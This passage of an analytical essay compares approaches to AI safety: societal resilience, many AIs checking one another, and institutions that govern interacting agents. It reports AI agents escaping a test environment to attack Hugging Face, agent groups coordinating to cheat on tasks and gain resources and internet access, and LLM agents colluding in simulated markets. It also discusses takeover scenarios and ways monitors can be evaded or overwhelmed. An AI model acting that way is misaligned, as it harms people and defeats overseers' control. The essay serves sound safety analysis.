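Amodei's proposed law, which would let the government block a model's release or internal use, clearly has the first feature. It has the second when the danger is a terrorist using a chatbot, but hardly when the danger is a company's own agent escaping from its laboratory. It would not have the third if Congress passed it in the usual way, so by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test it is milder than an emergency order to the same effect. They accept that tests before release could give defenders useful time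 and that limits on access might help in the short run, so in practice they are quite close to Toner.

One weakness of spreading defences across society is that an attacker can pick the worst-protected target. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. When a criminal locks one school's computers, most of the damage stays at that school, but a contagious disease that gets past one country's checks endangers every other country. Their case is therefore stronger for most cybercrime than for pandemics.

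They support it with the history of computer security. Programs that search for software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The authors grant that such transitions can be rough. When worms and similar attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

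Kapoor and Narayanan also try to explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislation, money, and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, while a restriction may take only an order from the executive to a few companies. They blame the US federal government for accumulating too many veto points, and they would rather repair ordinary policymaking than work around it. Repair may be the right approach in the long run, but their preferred defence then depends on the institutions they describe as failing.

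### OpenAI's turn to resilience

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman told an audience in India that "AI resilience is a core safety strategy", though not the only one, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He predicted that open-source biology models would be able to help people create new pathogens, and said that society as a whole would have to defend itself. Even if OpenAI aligned its own models perfectly, people could still use other developers' models to create pathogens.

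Altman connected resilience with democracy. He said that sharing control of AI means "accepting that some things are going to go wrong" to avoid one enormous failure, by which he meant permanent totalitarian rule. This trade-off is attractive if the things that go wrong are small, but an engineered pandemic, the danger he had just described, might not be. He also called for urgent regulation and for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

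Later in the year Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out a programme for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. As Zaremba describes it, the work begins in four areas:

1. Biological resilience, with priority for measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
2. Cyber resilience, particularly for important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy.
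3. The safety of AI models, including independent institutions to evaluate them.
4. The effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research.

The third area is largely the same work as in position one, done by more people. "Resilience" is therefore broader here than "adaptation" is for Bernardi and colleagues, who take the models as given and ask what everyone else can do.

At the time of the essay, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about half of one per cent of the $25 billion it expects to spend "in the years ahead" on resilience and the life sciences together. Zaremba doesn't say how it will divide the money. The life sciences have received at least as much money so far, with $100 million in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced in September.

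OpenAI has separately committed $1 billion to cyber defence, beginning with the operators of essential services in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). It announced this soon after the Hugging Face attack in July. Because OpenAI also sells the technology that creates some of the need for such defences, critics could accuse it of shifting responsibility to the rest of society.

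Zaremba justifies the programme by comparing AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. After Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wiring, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code eventually made it safe enough for a child to switch on a light.

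The comparison with fire and electricity shows that a dangerous technology can become safe through many layers of protection that no single company provides. But, as with cars, several of those layers are in the product. Manufacturers insulate the wire, and laboratories test appliances before shops sell them. A criminal with an AI system also looks for gaps in the defences, which fire and electricity don't do. And fire and electricity are favourable examples, because people did manage to make them safe. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, governments have relied heavily on restriction.

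The biggest difference is speed, as Zaremba himself points out. By his account, society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has only years to do the same for AI.

### Harms that allow no recovery

Irreversible harms are part of the case for position one, and several holders of position two also raise the problem. Bernardi and colleagues concede that slow adaptation could be especially dangerous where damage is permanent. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors. Toner says she is much less confident in adaptation as an answer to AI takeover than to misuse, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

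One reply to this objection is that most adaptation happens before the damage. A laboratory that refuses a suspicious DNA order can prevent an epidemic, and clean air slows one down. The objection applies fully to remedy, which comes after the damage, but avoidance and defence can meet it if they work very reliably.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that pursued its instructions to absurd lengths would fail early. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this account, because the agents misbehaved during testing but still did harm outside OpenAI.

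Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their advice is risky if they are wrong. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would not help with open models that are already public.

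The most detailed reply is Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which challenges a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin argues that a world with technology that advanced would also have much better defences. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20.

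An epidemic dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles is commonly said to infect 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number down to between 0.7 and 1. A tenfold reduction, at the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave measles spreading. An attacker would also design around the defences. If tests missed a pathogen until it was too late to quarantine anyone, the threefold factor would be lost, leaving only a sixfold reduction. Buterin is counting on sensors that can recognise unfamiliar viruses in the environment to prevent this.

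He doesn't claim that such defences would save everyone. He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so it would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail. The risk of partial failure might deter an AI that weighs its risks, but not a terrorist who would be satisfied with killing a tenth of the population.

Buterin also says the argument depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate information so thoroughly that people no longer want to defend themselves. AI systems would probably design many of the defences, and if the best of these systems were working together against people, they could design the defences badly. Buterin still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence and supports alignment work. But he thinks defence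 is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants many actors to have capable AI.

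## Position three: many AIs will keep one another in check

Buterin wants many people to have capable AI so that they can defend themselves. Other supporters of plural AI expect the AI systems to provide part of that defense by monitoring one another. If a system or its owner became dangerous, the other systems would detect the danger and stop it.

Supporters of this position argue that nobody can guarantee an AI system will behave well, because training is imperfect and the owner may have bad intentions. Nobody can correct a badly behaved system that already holds most of the power, but rivals of similar strength can expose it and join forces against it. Supporters say human societies already work this way, since courts, elections, newspapers and competing firms restrain powerful people without first making them good.

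### Naam's two futures

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a world run by one superintelligence, whose trustworthy builders happened to finish first, with a world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the second world, like those that followed the printing press and the mobile phone. But he blames too much concentration of power for some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, and he says the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep AI in a few hands.

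The history is more mixed than Naam suggests. The dictators of the last century rose in a world of many rival states. Those rivals defeated some of them, which fits Naam's argument, but only after wars that killed tens of millions of people, and other dictators died in office. Runaway AI has also become less hypothetical. In July 2026, the month Naam wrote the essay, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though they were nowhere near taking over the world.

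One reader of the essay asked Naam to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison leaves out what supporters of plural AI find special about AI, which is that one system, unlike a bomb, might be able to detect and block an attack by another. It is harder to say whether it would do so, but Robin Hanson and David Brin have given different reasons to think it might.

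### Hanson's shared law

In 2009 the economist Hanson attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the bigger picture (*Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson 2009). He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where they could prosper and where the law protected their lives and property, rather than choosing by how its people had answered a survey about values.

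Hanson applied the same reasoning to robots, by which he meant AIs of all kinds. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be more like retirees in a foreign country, with little to sell and dependent on their neighbours to respect their savings. Hanson thought this could go well for a long time if the robots applied the same law to people as to one another. Presumably the robots would hesitate to break a law that also protected them from one another.

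A reader objected that anyone who can build robots to value obeying the law can give them other good values too, so Hanson's proposal needs alignment after all. Hanson could answer that many people obey the law to avoid punishment, whatever they value. But this works for robots only if somebody is strong enough to punish them. A retiree abroad relies on a police force stronger than any neighbour, and in Hanson's later era the robots would presumably run the police.

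### Brin's informers

Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, argued in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete under rules and hold one another accountable. He thought most experts imagined AI as programs run by a few giant institutions, copies spreading uncontrollably, or a single merged machine, which he compared to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively. He proposed that AIs should instead be distinct individuals of roughly equal strength, rewarded for reporting one another's misconduct.

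An AI can copy itself and run in many places at once, so Brin needed a way to tell which AI had done what. He suggested that every highly capable AI keep what he called a soul kernel in one specific piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. Customers and rival AIs could check the kernel like a driver's licence and refuse to deal with any AI that didn't have one. A less capable AI would need a more capable one to vouch for it. An AI that exposed wrongdoing might earn extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

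This scheme is attractive because the checkers would improve along with the AIs they check, while human regulators would fall behind. It also wouldn't require anyone to list every kind of misconduct in advance. However, rewarding AIs for accusing others would also encourage false accusations, so the scheme needs something like a court, which Brin declined to design. The kernel also wouldn't show whether two registered AIs were separate in any useful sense, since one company could register a thousand copies of the same model. Brin wrote that he didn't know whether his proposal would work.

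### Altman's trillion AIs

In October 2026 Sam Altman discussed the idea with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a conversation released as Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Parekh reports that Altman would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman called society remarkably robust because many people keep one another in check and collaborate. He once worried that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents more promising.

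Altman had given part of his reasoning in an August interview. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he fears that AI will become so capable that people lose control of it, and that in trying to prevent this, the world will let power concentrate in a few companies, models or individuals.

Parekh has held a similar view since 2024, when he wrote that any one AI taking over the world would be "as remote as any one human taking over the world." The comparison isn't reassuring because an AI, unlike a person, might become a thousand times as capable as everyone else or make a million copies of itself with the same goals.

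A trillion AIs run by three companies would not be plural AI. Naam is clearer on this point than Altman, whose company would hope to supply many of those AIs. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), an interview he republished in November, Naam says that several competing companies with closed models are much safer than one laboratory, and that open-weight models add more protection.

### What mutual checking needs

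The rivals need comparable power, and they have to keep it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how they could lose it even if every AI obeyed its owner, because sooner or later an owner might tell an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Suppose that ten systems start out equal (the numbers are invented). One goes into hiding and doubles its capability every month, while the other nine double theirs every two months. After six months, the hidden system has grown 64-fold and each of the others 8-fold, so the nine together are still ahead, 72 to 64. A month later, the hidden system is ahead, 128 to about 102. Adding up capabilities like this is crude, but it shows why an equal start isn't enough, since the nine would also have to find the hidden system within months.

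The checkers also have to make different mistakes. If each of ten independent checkers has a 30% chance of catching some kind of misconduct, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all have the same blind spots, that chance is 70%, the same as with a single checker. Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so the models' mistakes may not be independent.

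The AIs doing the checking also need a motive. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* relays an objection from the writer Michael Anissimov, who replied to an earlier piece by Brin that it was somewhat anthropomorphic to assume AIs would care about an invitation to join a human political system. Brin's rewards partly answer this, because an AI with almost any goal can use more computing power. Naam's version avoids most of the difficulty because people would supply the motive. He would like the AI community "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs", and companies already have an obvious interest in finding faults in a competitor's product.

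Finally, the AIs' checks on one another have to benefit people. Two gangs can restrain each other for years without helping their neighbours. When rival lawyers restrain each other, clients benefit because they pay the lawyers and can dismiss them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) adds that people still haven't learned to live together after thousands of years, and that AIs have a different mix of skills from people and change at a different speed.

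Eliezer Yudkowsky, Andrew Critch, and Jan Kulveit and his co-authors each describe a way people could lose even in a world with many AIs, none of them dominant.

### Yudkowsky: the AIs could make a deal

Yudkowsky is among the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* describes Yudkowsky's long-running debate with Hanson. One of Yudkowsky's premises is that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence the right goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, concludes that superintelligent AIs are very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

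He thought that having many such AIs would not help, because they could bargain with one another. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thought the twenty would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. They might examine one another's code to learn which promises to trust. People can't reliably do that, so they couldn't join the agreement. The AIs would keep the peace among themselves, as proponents of the plural argument expect, and divide up what people had owned.

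Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that in the summer of 2026 groups of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. The agents debated, put pressure on one another and chose leaders. This is some evidence against the hope that agents will report one another. But the episodes they describe at OpenAI involved agents inside one company, and agents built by rival companies may find it harder to cooperate.

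Drexler's reply, that agents with different aims have no standard way to merge those aims, also applies here, though the AIs in Yudkowsky's story would only need a treaty. Hanson's shared law suggests a better answer. If the AIs agree to rob the weakest party, the weakest AI has to wonder whether it will be next. The temptation to rob people also depends on how much they own. If ten AIs control 9.9% of the world each and people control 1%, taking that 1% raises each AI's holding only to 10%, which may not be worth damaging the law. If people control half, taking it doubles each AI's holding.

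This answer might protect a small human share among cautious AIs, but it would fail if the AIs could draw a firm line between themselves and people, which would be easier if they were far more capable than any person. If the AIs were only slightly superhuman, people could still understand many of their agreements, catch some of their plots and switch off some of the plotters. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that a single human-level AI, running at normal human speed, couldn't take over the world or even get past a large company's security alone, so researchers can study it safely. That argument is less reassuring for billions of copies running together.

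### Critch: competition without a rebel

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch, who wrote ARCHES with Krueger, described how AIs could cause a catastrophe without conspiring. In his story, companies adopt AI that first helps managers and then does their jobs. The most automated companies make decisions and close deals fastest, so they win business from the rest. They come to trade mostly with one another, too quickly for their human directors to follow. Eventually this network of companies uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

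In Critch's story, no AI has to seize power, and replacing the participants with others makes little difference. If one company slows down out of concern for people, a competitor takes its customers. Rivals don't act as a check, because competition from them keeps each company from slowing down. An AI looking for misconduct might find none, since every company might be acting within the law.

Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against value systems he calls "locust-like". They might, if acting on good values slows growth. If two companies start equal, and one reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year while the other spends some of its profit on human welfare and grows by 15%, the first will be more than eight times as large as the second after 50 years. Real companies don't grow steadily for 50 years, but the one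 that reinvests more would still tend to pull ahead.

One reply is that the companies in Critch's scenario eventually destroy their own shareholders, who presumably don't want that. If the shareholders order their AIs to stop and the AIs refuse, alignment has failed. If the AIs would obey but no company dares to stop first, the shareholders and their governments have a coordination problem, and AIs that served them could help negotiate and police an agreement. Governments solved a similar problem with the Montreal Protocol. This reply holds as long as people notice the harm while they can still enforce a rule, but rivalry among AIs does nothing to ensure that they will.

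### Kulveit: institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Krueger and four others, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its songs and ideas. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by threatening to strike, emigrate, stop buying or refuse to fight. If AI fills all these roles, the threats lose their force, even if every AI does exactly what its user asks.

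The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people might use their wealth to win favourable laws, and a government that collects most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and his co-authors think that people could lose their influence this way without a sudden takeover, perhaps permanently.

This undermines the fourth step of the case for plural AI. Courts, elections and competing firms have restrained powerful people in societies where the powerful depended on everyone else. A society of competing AIs could keep all those institutions but lose the dependence that made them work for ordinary people.

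Supporters of plural AI can reply that people also have formal powers, such as votes and property, and that broad access to AI would help them use these powers. A citizen with a good AI adviser could read a tax bill or follow what a ministry is doing. Norway's case is somewhat encouraging, because its government earns a great deal from oil, which needs few workers, and still answers to voters. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found the oil, and many oil states have remained dictatorships. The reply therefore works best where people secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

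### Keeping the AIs only slightly superhuman

Altman's preference for slightly superhuman AIs helps most against Yudkowsky's objection. It helps much less against Critch's or Kulveit's, because an AI only has to be better or cheaper than a person to replace one at work. It also raises the problem of how to keep a trillion AIs only slightly superhuman.

Altman's version of position three still includes position one, because he doesn't expect mutual checking to be enough. According to Parekh, Altman said in the October interview that confining powerful models works up to a point, and that monitoring them, including their internal activity, works beyond that. Eventually, he said, people need real confidence that the models are aligned with whoever runs them and want humans to stay in control.

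On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

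To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. But perplexity describes only one model at a time, so a laboratory could stay within the limit and still run a million copies that together accomplish far more than one could. This is a serious gap in a plan for a world of a trillion AIs.

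On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He wants limits on how fast and how far it can go. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that such limits seem more important than letting everybody use new models before the developers use them for automated research.

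Enforcing such a limit on every laboratory would take the kind of concentrated power that plural AI is supposed to avoid. Naam warns that the remedies people propose for misuse are "themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power." Asked what would change his mind, he says he would have to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Altman seems closer to believing this, since he and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Naam's test concerns a single model, and the dangers that Critch and Kulveit describe come from many ordinary systems acting together, so even strong evidence of those dangers would not meet his test.

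## Position four: interacting AIs need institutions of their own

Because of dangers like those Critch and Kulveit describe, people who hold the fourth position think a world of many AIs is unsafe unless somebody governs how the AIs deal with one another. Competition among people works as well as it does partly because courts, contracts and regulators shape it. AI agents have very few such institutions so far.

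### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another, by design or by chance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways such a system can fail, depending on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian drivers do. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2.

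In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without hurting the others. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are examples. An AI assistant might also reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well, but if everyone's assistant did it, nobody could get a table.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and researchers linked the change to 28% higher margins in markets with two competitors.

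Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. But greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse, because it also helps agents pursue selfish goals or keep a cartel together. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't solve either problem.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses a fishing fleet to explain how good behaviour can wear away. A hundred boats set out, and a radio message warns them of whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains will turn back. Bariach and Law write that AI agents will work in waters with "no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep anyone in line". They accept that safer agents make a safer environment, but any large environment will also contain some agents that nobody has aligned, and these may do better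 than the rest. They call populations "unruly swarms" when aligning the agents one at a time doesn't make the population's behaviour predictable.

Like the models that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, an honest agent may not see that it is helping a fraudster. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) points out that banks build alarms for unusual transactions into their systems rather than rely on tellers to notice fraud. CIP adds that a model's good behavior can do harm if developers see it refuse a malicious request and decide they can skip other security controls.

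### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a patchwork AGI. The idea draws heavily on Drexler's AI services.

In their example, agent A takes on a financial report and asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, agent D analyses them by running code, and A writes up the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do it alone. With enough agents that can find and hire one another, the network might eventually do nearly everything people can.

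Tomašev and colleagues, writing in December 2025, give economic reasons for expecting this. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and developers build specialists to meet the demand. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for these agents to work together. Individual models also had uneven skills at the time, and Tomašev and colleagues noted that most could handle only software tasks of less than three hours.

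A patchwork AGI would be hard to test because no developer would have built all of it. It might form gradually, or suddenly if somebody released a better orchestrator, a program that divides up work and assigns it to agents. People might not notice for a while. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve many kinds of problems that none of their members can solve alone.

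They also think a network of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can record the messages and payments that pass between agents, while the reasoning inside a single model is much harder to inspect.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade services in a controlled market, with four layers of protection:

1. Market design: the rules, prices and limits under which agents deal with one another.
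2. Baseline agent safety: standards each agent must meet before it enters, including alignment, resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it.
3. Monitoring and oversight: people and software that watch the market, attack it to find weaknesses, and investigate failures.
4. Regulation: liability law, insurance, international agreements, and measures against any group of agents that gains too much power.

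The second layer is the work that position one assigns to developers, so position four adds to that work. Tomašev and colleagues expect every layer to have faults and rely on those faults being largely unrelated. That may be optimistic when AI systems oversee other AI systems. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) warns that supervising models resemble the agents they watch, so they can share those agents' biases or even collude with them.

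Most of the new proposals are in the first layer, starting with insulation, which would separate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a sandbox with a few openings, because completely isolated agents would have little useful to do. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and a person would approve a payment or a message before it left.

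Each agent would also have an identity that it couldn't forge, recorded in a central register and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. If an agent created another agent, the same owner would answer for both. Tying agents to owners fills a gap in Brin's scheme, because a thousand copies of one company's model would all show the same owner. A log that nobody could alter would record what each agent did, so investigators could trace a harm back through a chain of agents.

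*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, makes a broader case for shared systems of this kind. It compares them with HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached.

The register would help only with agents that have an owner. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) carries the abstract of a law article that distinguishes agents whose owners are hidden from agents that have no owner. If registered agents refused to deal with unregistered ones, most hidden owners would have to identify themselves. An ownerless agent would be shut out of the market, but it could still attack from outside, and its victims would have nobody to sue.

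An owner may also turn out to be a company with no money. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require a deposit before an agent took on high-risk work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. A larger deposit is a stronger deterrent but makes it harder for small firms to take part.

Circuit breakers are automatic rules that slow or stop activity when something looks badly wrong. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, recalls two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs tracked each other's prices in 2011, until an out-of-print biology book was listed at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. A circuit breaker might first raise the cost of each transaction for the two programs or limit how often they could act. It would pause the whole market only if the problem were much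 wider.

### Charging for harm to others

Some agents will do harm that is too small or too common for anyone to investigate. For these cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause others. Their example is a database shared by many agents. If one agent fills it with repetitive text, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate.

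Suppose an agent can add 10,000 automatic summaries, each worth half a cent to its owner, for a total of $50 (all these numbers are invented). A completely redundant entry costs the other users a total of one cent. If the summaries are 95% redundant, they cost the others 0.95 cents each, or $95 in all. Without a fee, the agent adds them, and everyone together is $45 worse off. With a fee equal to the harm, the owner would pay $95 to gain $50, so the agent leaves the summaries out. The agent would still add a batch that was only 10% redundant, because the fee would be $10.

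The calculation is easy once the burden each entry places on the others is known, but that burden is hard to measure in practice. Tomašev and colleagues also admit that redundancy can be useful. If two laboratories reach the same result independently, the second report repeats the first but makes the result more believable, and a fee based on similarity would discourage such reports.

A very small charge on every interaction between agents would be simpler. It would hardly affect an assistant that makes one restaurant booking, but it might deter an assistant from making two hundred. The idea comes from proposed taxes on financial transactions, and it has drawbacks too.

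### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) takes up DeepMind's call for ways to put such controls into practice. It distinguishes a norm, which tells an agent what it must do, from a rule, which adds a penalty for disobeying. It argues that training and written instructions give agents only norms, which a capable agent may ignore when it has something to gain.

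Their governance graph sets out the consequences of breaking the rules. It is a public map of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A public file states which behaviour triggers each move. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in the agents' visible behaviour. Another, the Controller, imposes the penalty stated in the file and records it permanently. An agent can return to good standing by behaving well.

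The scheme requires agents to respond to penalties, but not to have good values. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose ignoring the whale warning is worth $1,000 to a fishing captain and the harbourmaster catches one offender in four. The fine must then be at least $4,000.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that this approach copes better with large numbers of agents. Checking every pair for bad interactions would mean checking 4,950 pairs among 100 agents and 499,500 among 1,000, while one graph can cover them all. This advantage is limited because the graph works only if its penalties exceed what agents can gain by cheating. More capable agents may find bigger gains or hide them better, so somebody would have to keep checking the graph. Pierucci and colleagues concede that their method moves the alignment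 problem from the design of agents to the design of institutions, and that each field may need a different graph.

In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents run rival firms in a simulated market for two goods. In each round the agents chose how much of each good to produce, and a good's price fell as its total supply rose. Earlier research had found that AI agents tend to divide such a market, each taking one good, even though they can't talk to each other.

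The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each with itself and with the others. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and a governance graph. Under the graph, fines rose from 35% of a round's profits to 100% for repeat offenders. The researchers graded each run by how far the firms had divided the market.

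| Condition | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was worse with the ban than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. But the agents didn't simply learn to obey, since the Controller imposed 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

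This is good evidence that penalties work better on these models than a written ban, but weaker evidence that the firms competed properly. The Oracle looked for signs such as specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers graded the runs on the same two measures, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid what the Oracle measured. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that customers benefited, though the fines may explain part of the fall. The market also had only two firms, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

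Tomašev and colleagues share this worry and would keep some of the triggers secret, as auditors do. This seems to conflict with a graph whose advantage is that everyone can read it. The two ideas can be combined, as when police enforce a public speed limit and a public fine with unmarked cars. Outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the enforcer treated everyone equally.

### Who writes and enforces the rules

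Someone has to run the register, set the fees and decide when to halt the market. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this requires some central infrastructure, and that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture it and use it as a weapon. An authority that could suspend any agent would be something like Bostrom's singleton, at least within the agents' economy, and a bad one would be just as hard to escape.

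Baronchelli thinks a single ruler is less likely than several. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as in financial markets, where an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can overrule either. Dividing powers makes capture harder but slows decisions, which is awkward when agents act within seconds.

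Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach a person with the authority to correct the result. Some people may not know that they have lost out. He describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for 69 employees in December 2025, in which AI agents bought and sold the employees' belongings. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did. An institution that relied on complaints would have missed this problem, so it would need staff to look for harms that nobody reports.

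### Whether insulation can last

Agents in a sandbox are useful only if they can affect the world outside it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, because every channel that makes the sandboxed market more valuable is also a possible way out. The Hugging Face attack is a bad sign, because OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its test environment closed, whereas customers of a commercial market would keep asking for more openings.

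Human approval would also become expensive. If 1,000 agents each took 100 consequential actions a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each action, the market would need about 208 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break (again, the numbers are invented). Hurried reviewers tend to approve whatever they are shown, and Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate them. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can't follow more than about ten agents and would outlaw large swarms. Such a ban would solve the reviewers' problem, but businesses would lose most of what they want from agents.

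Competition has the same effect. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose one without them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. This should work when a mistake would hurt the customer, as with an agent that handles the customer's own money, but it works badly when a mistake would hurt strangers, because the customer has little reason to pay for their safety. Those cases require the fourth layer, with laws or compulsory insurance that make the agent's owner bear the cost of mistakes.

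Insulation also depends on somebody building the sandbox before the agents start trading. Baronchelli relays a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that, on the present course, an economy of agents will emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. Identity, logs and fees could still be added later, one platform at a time, but insulation would be much harder to add because businesses would have to give up connections they already depended on.

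### What remains of the patchwork

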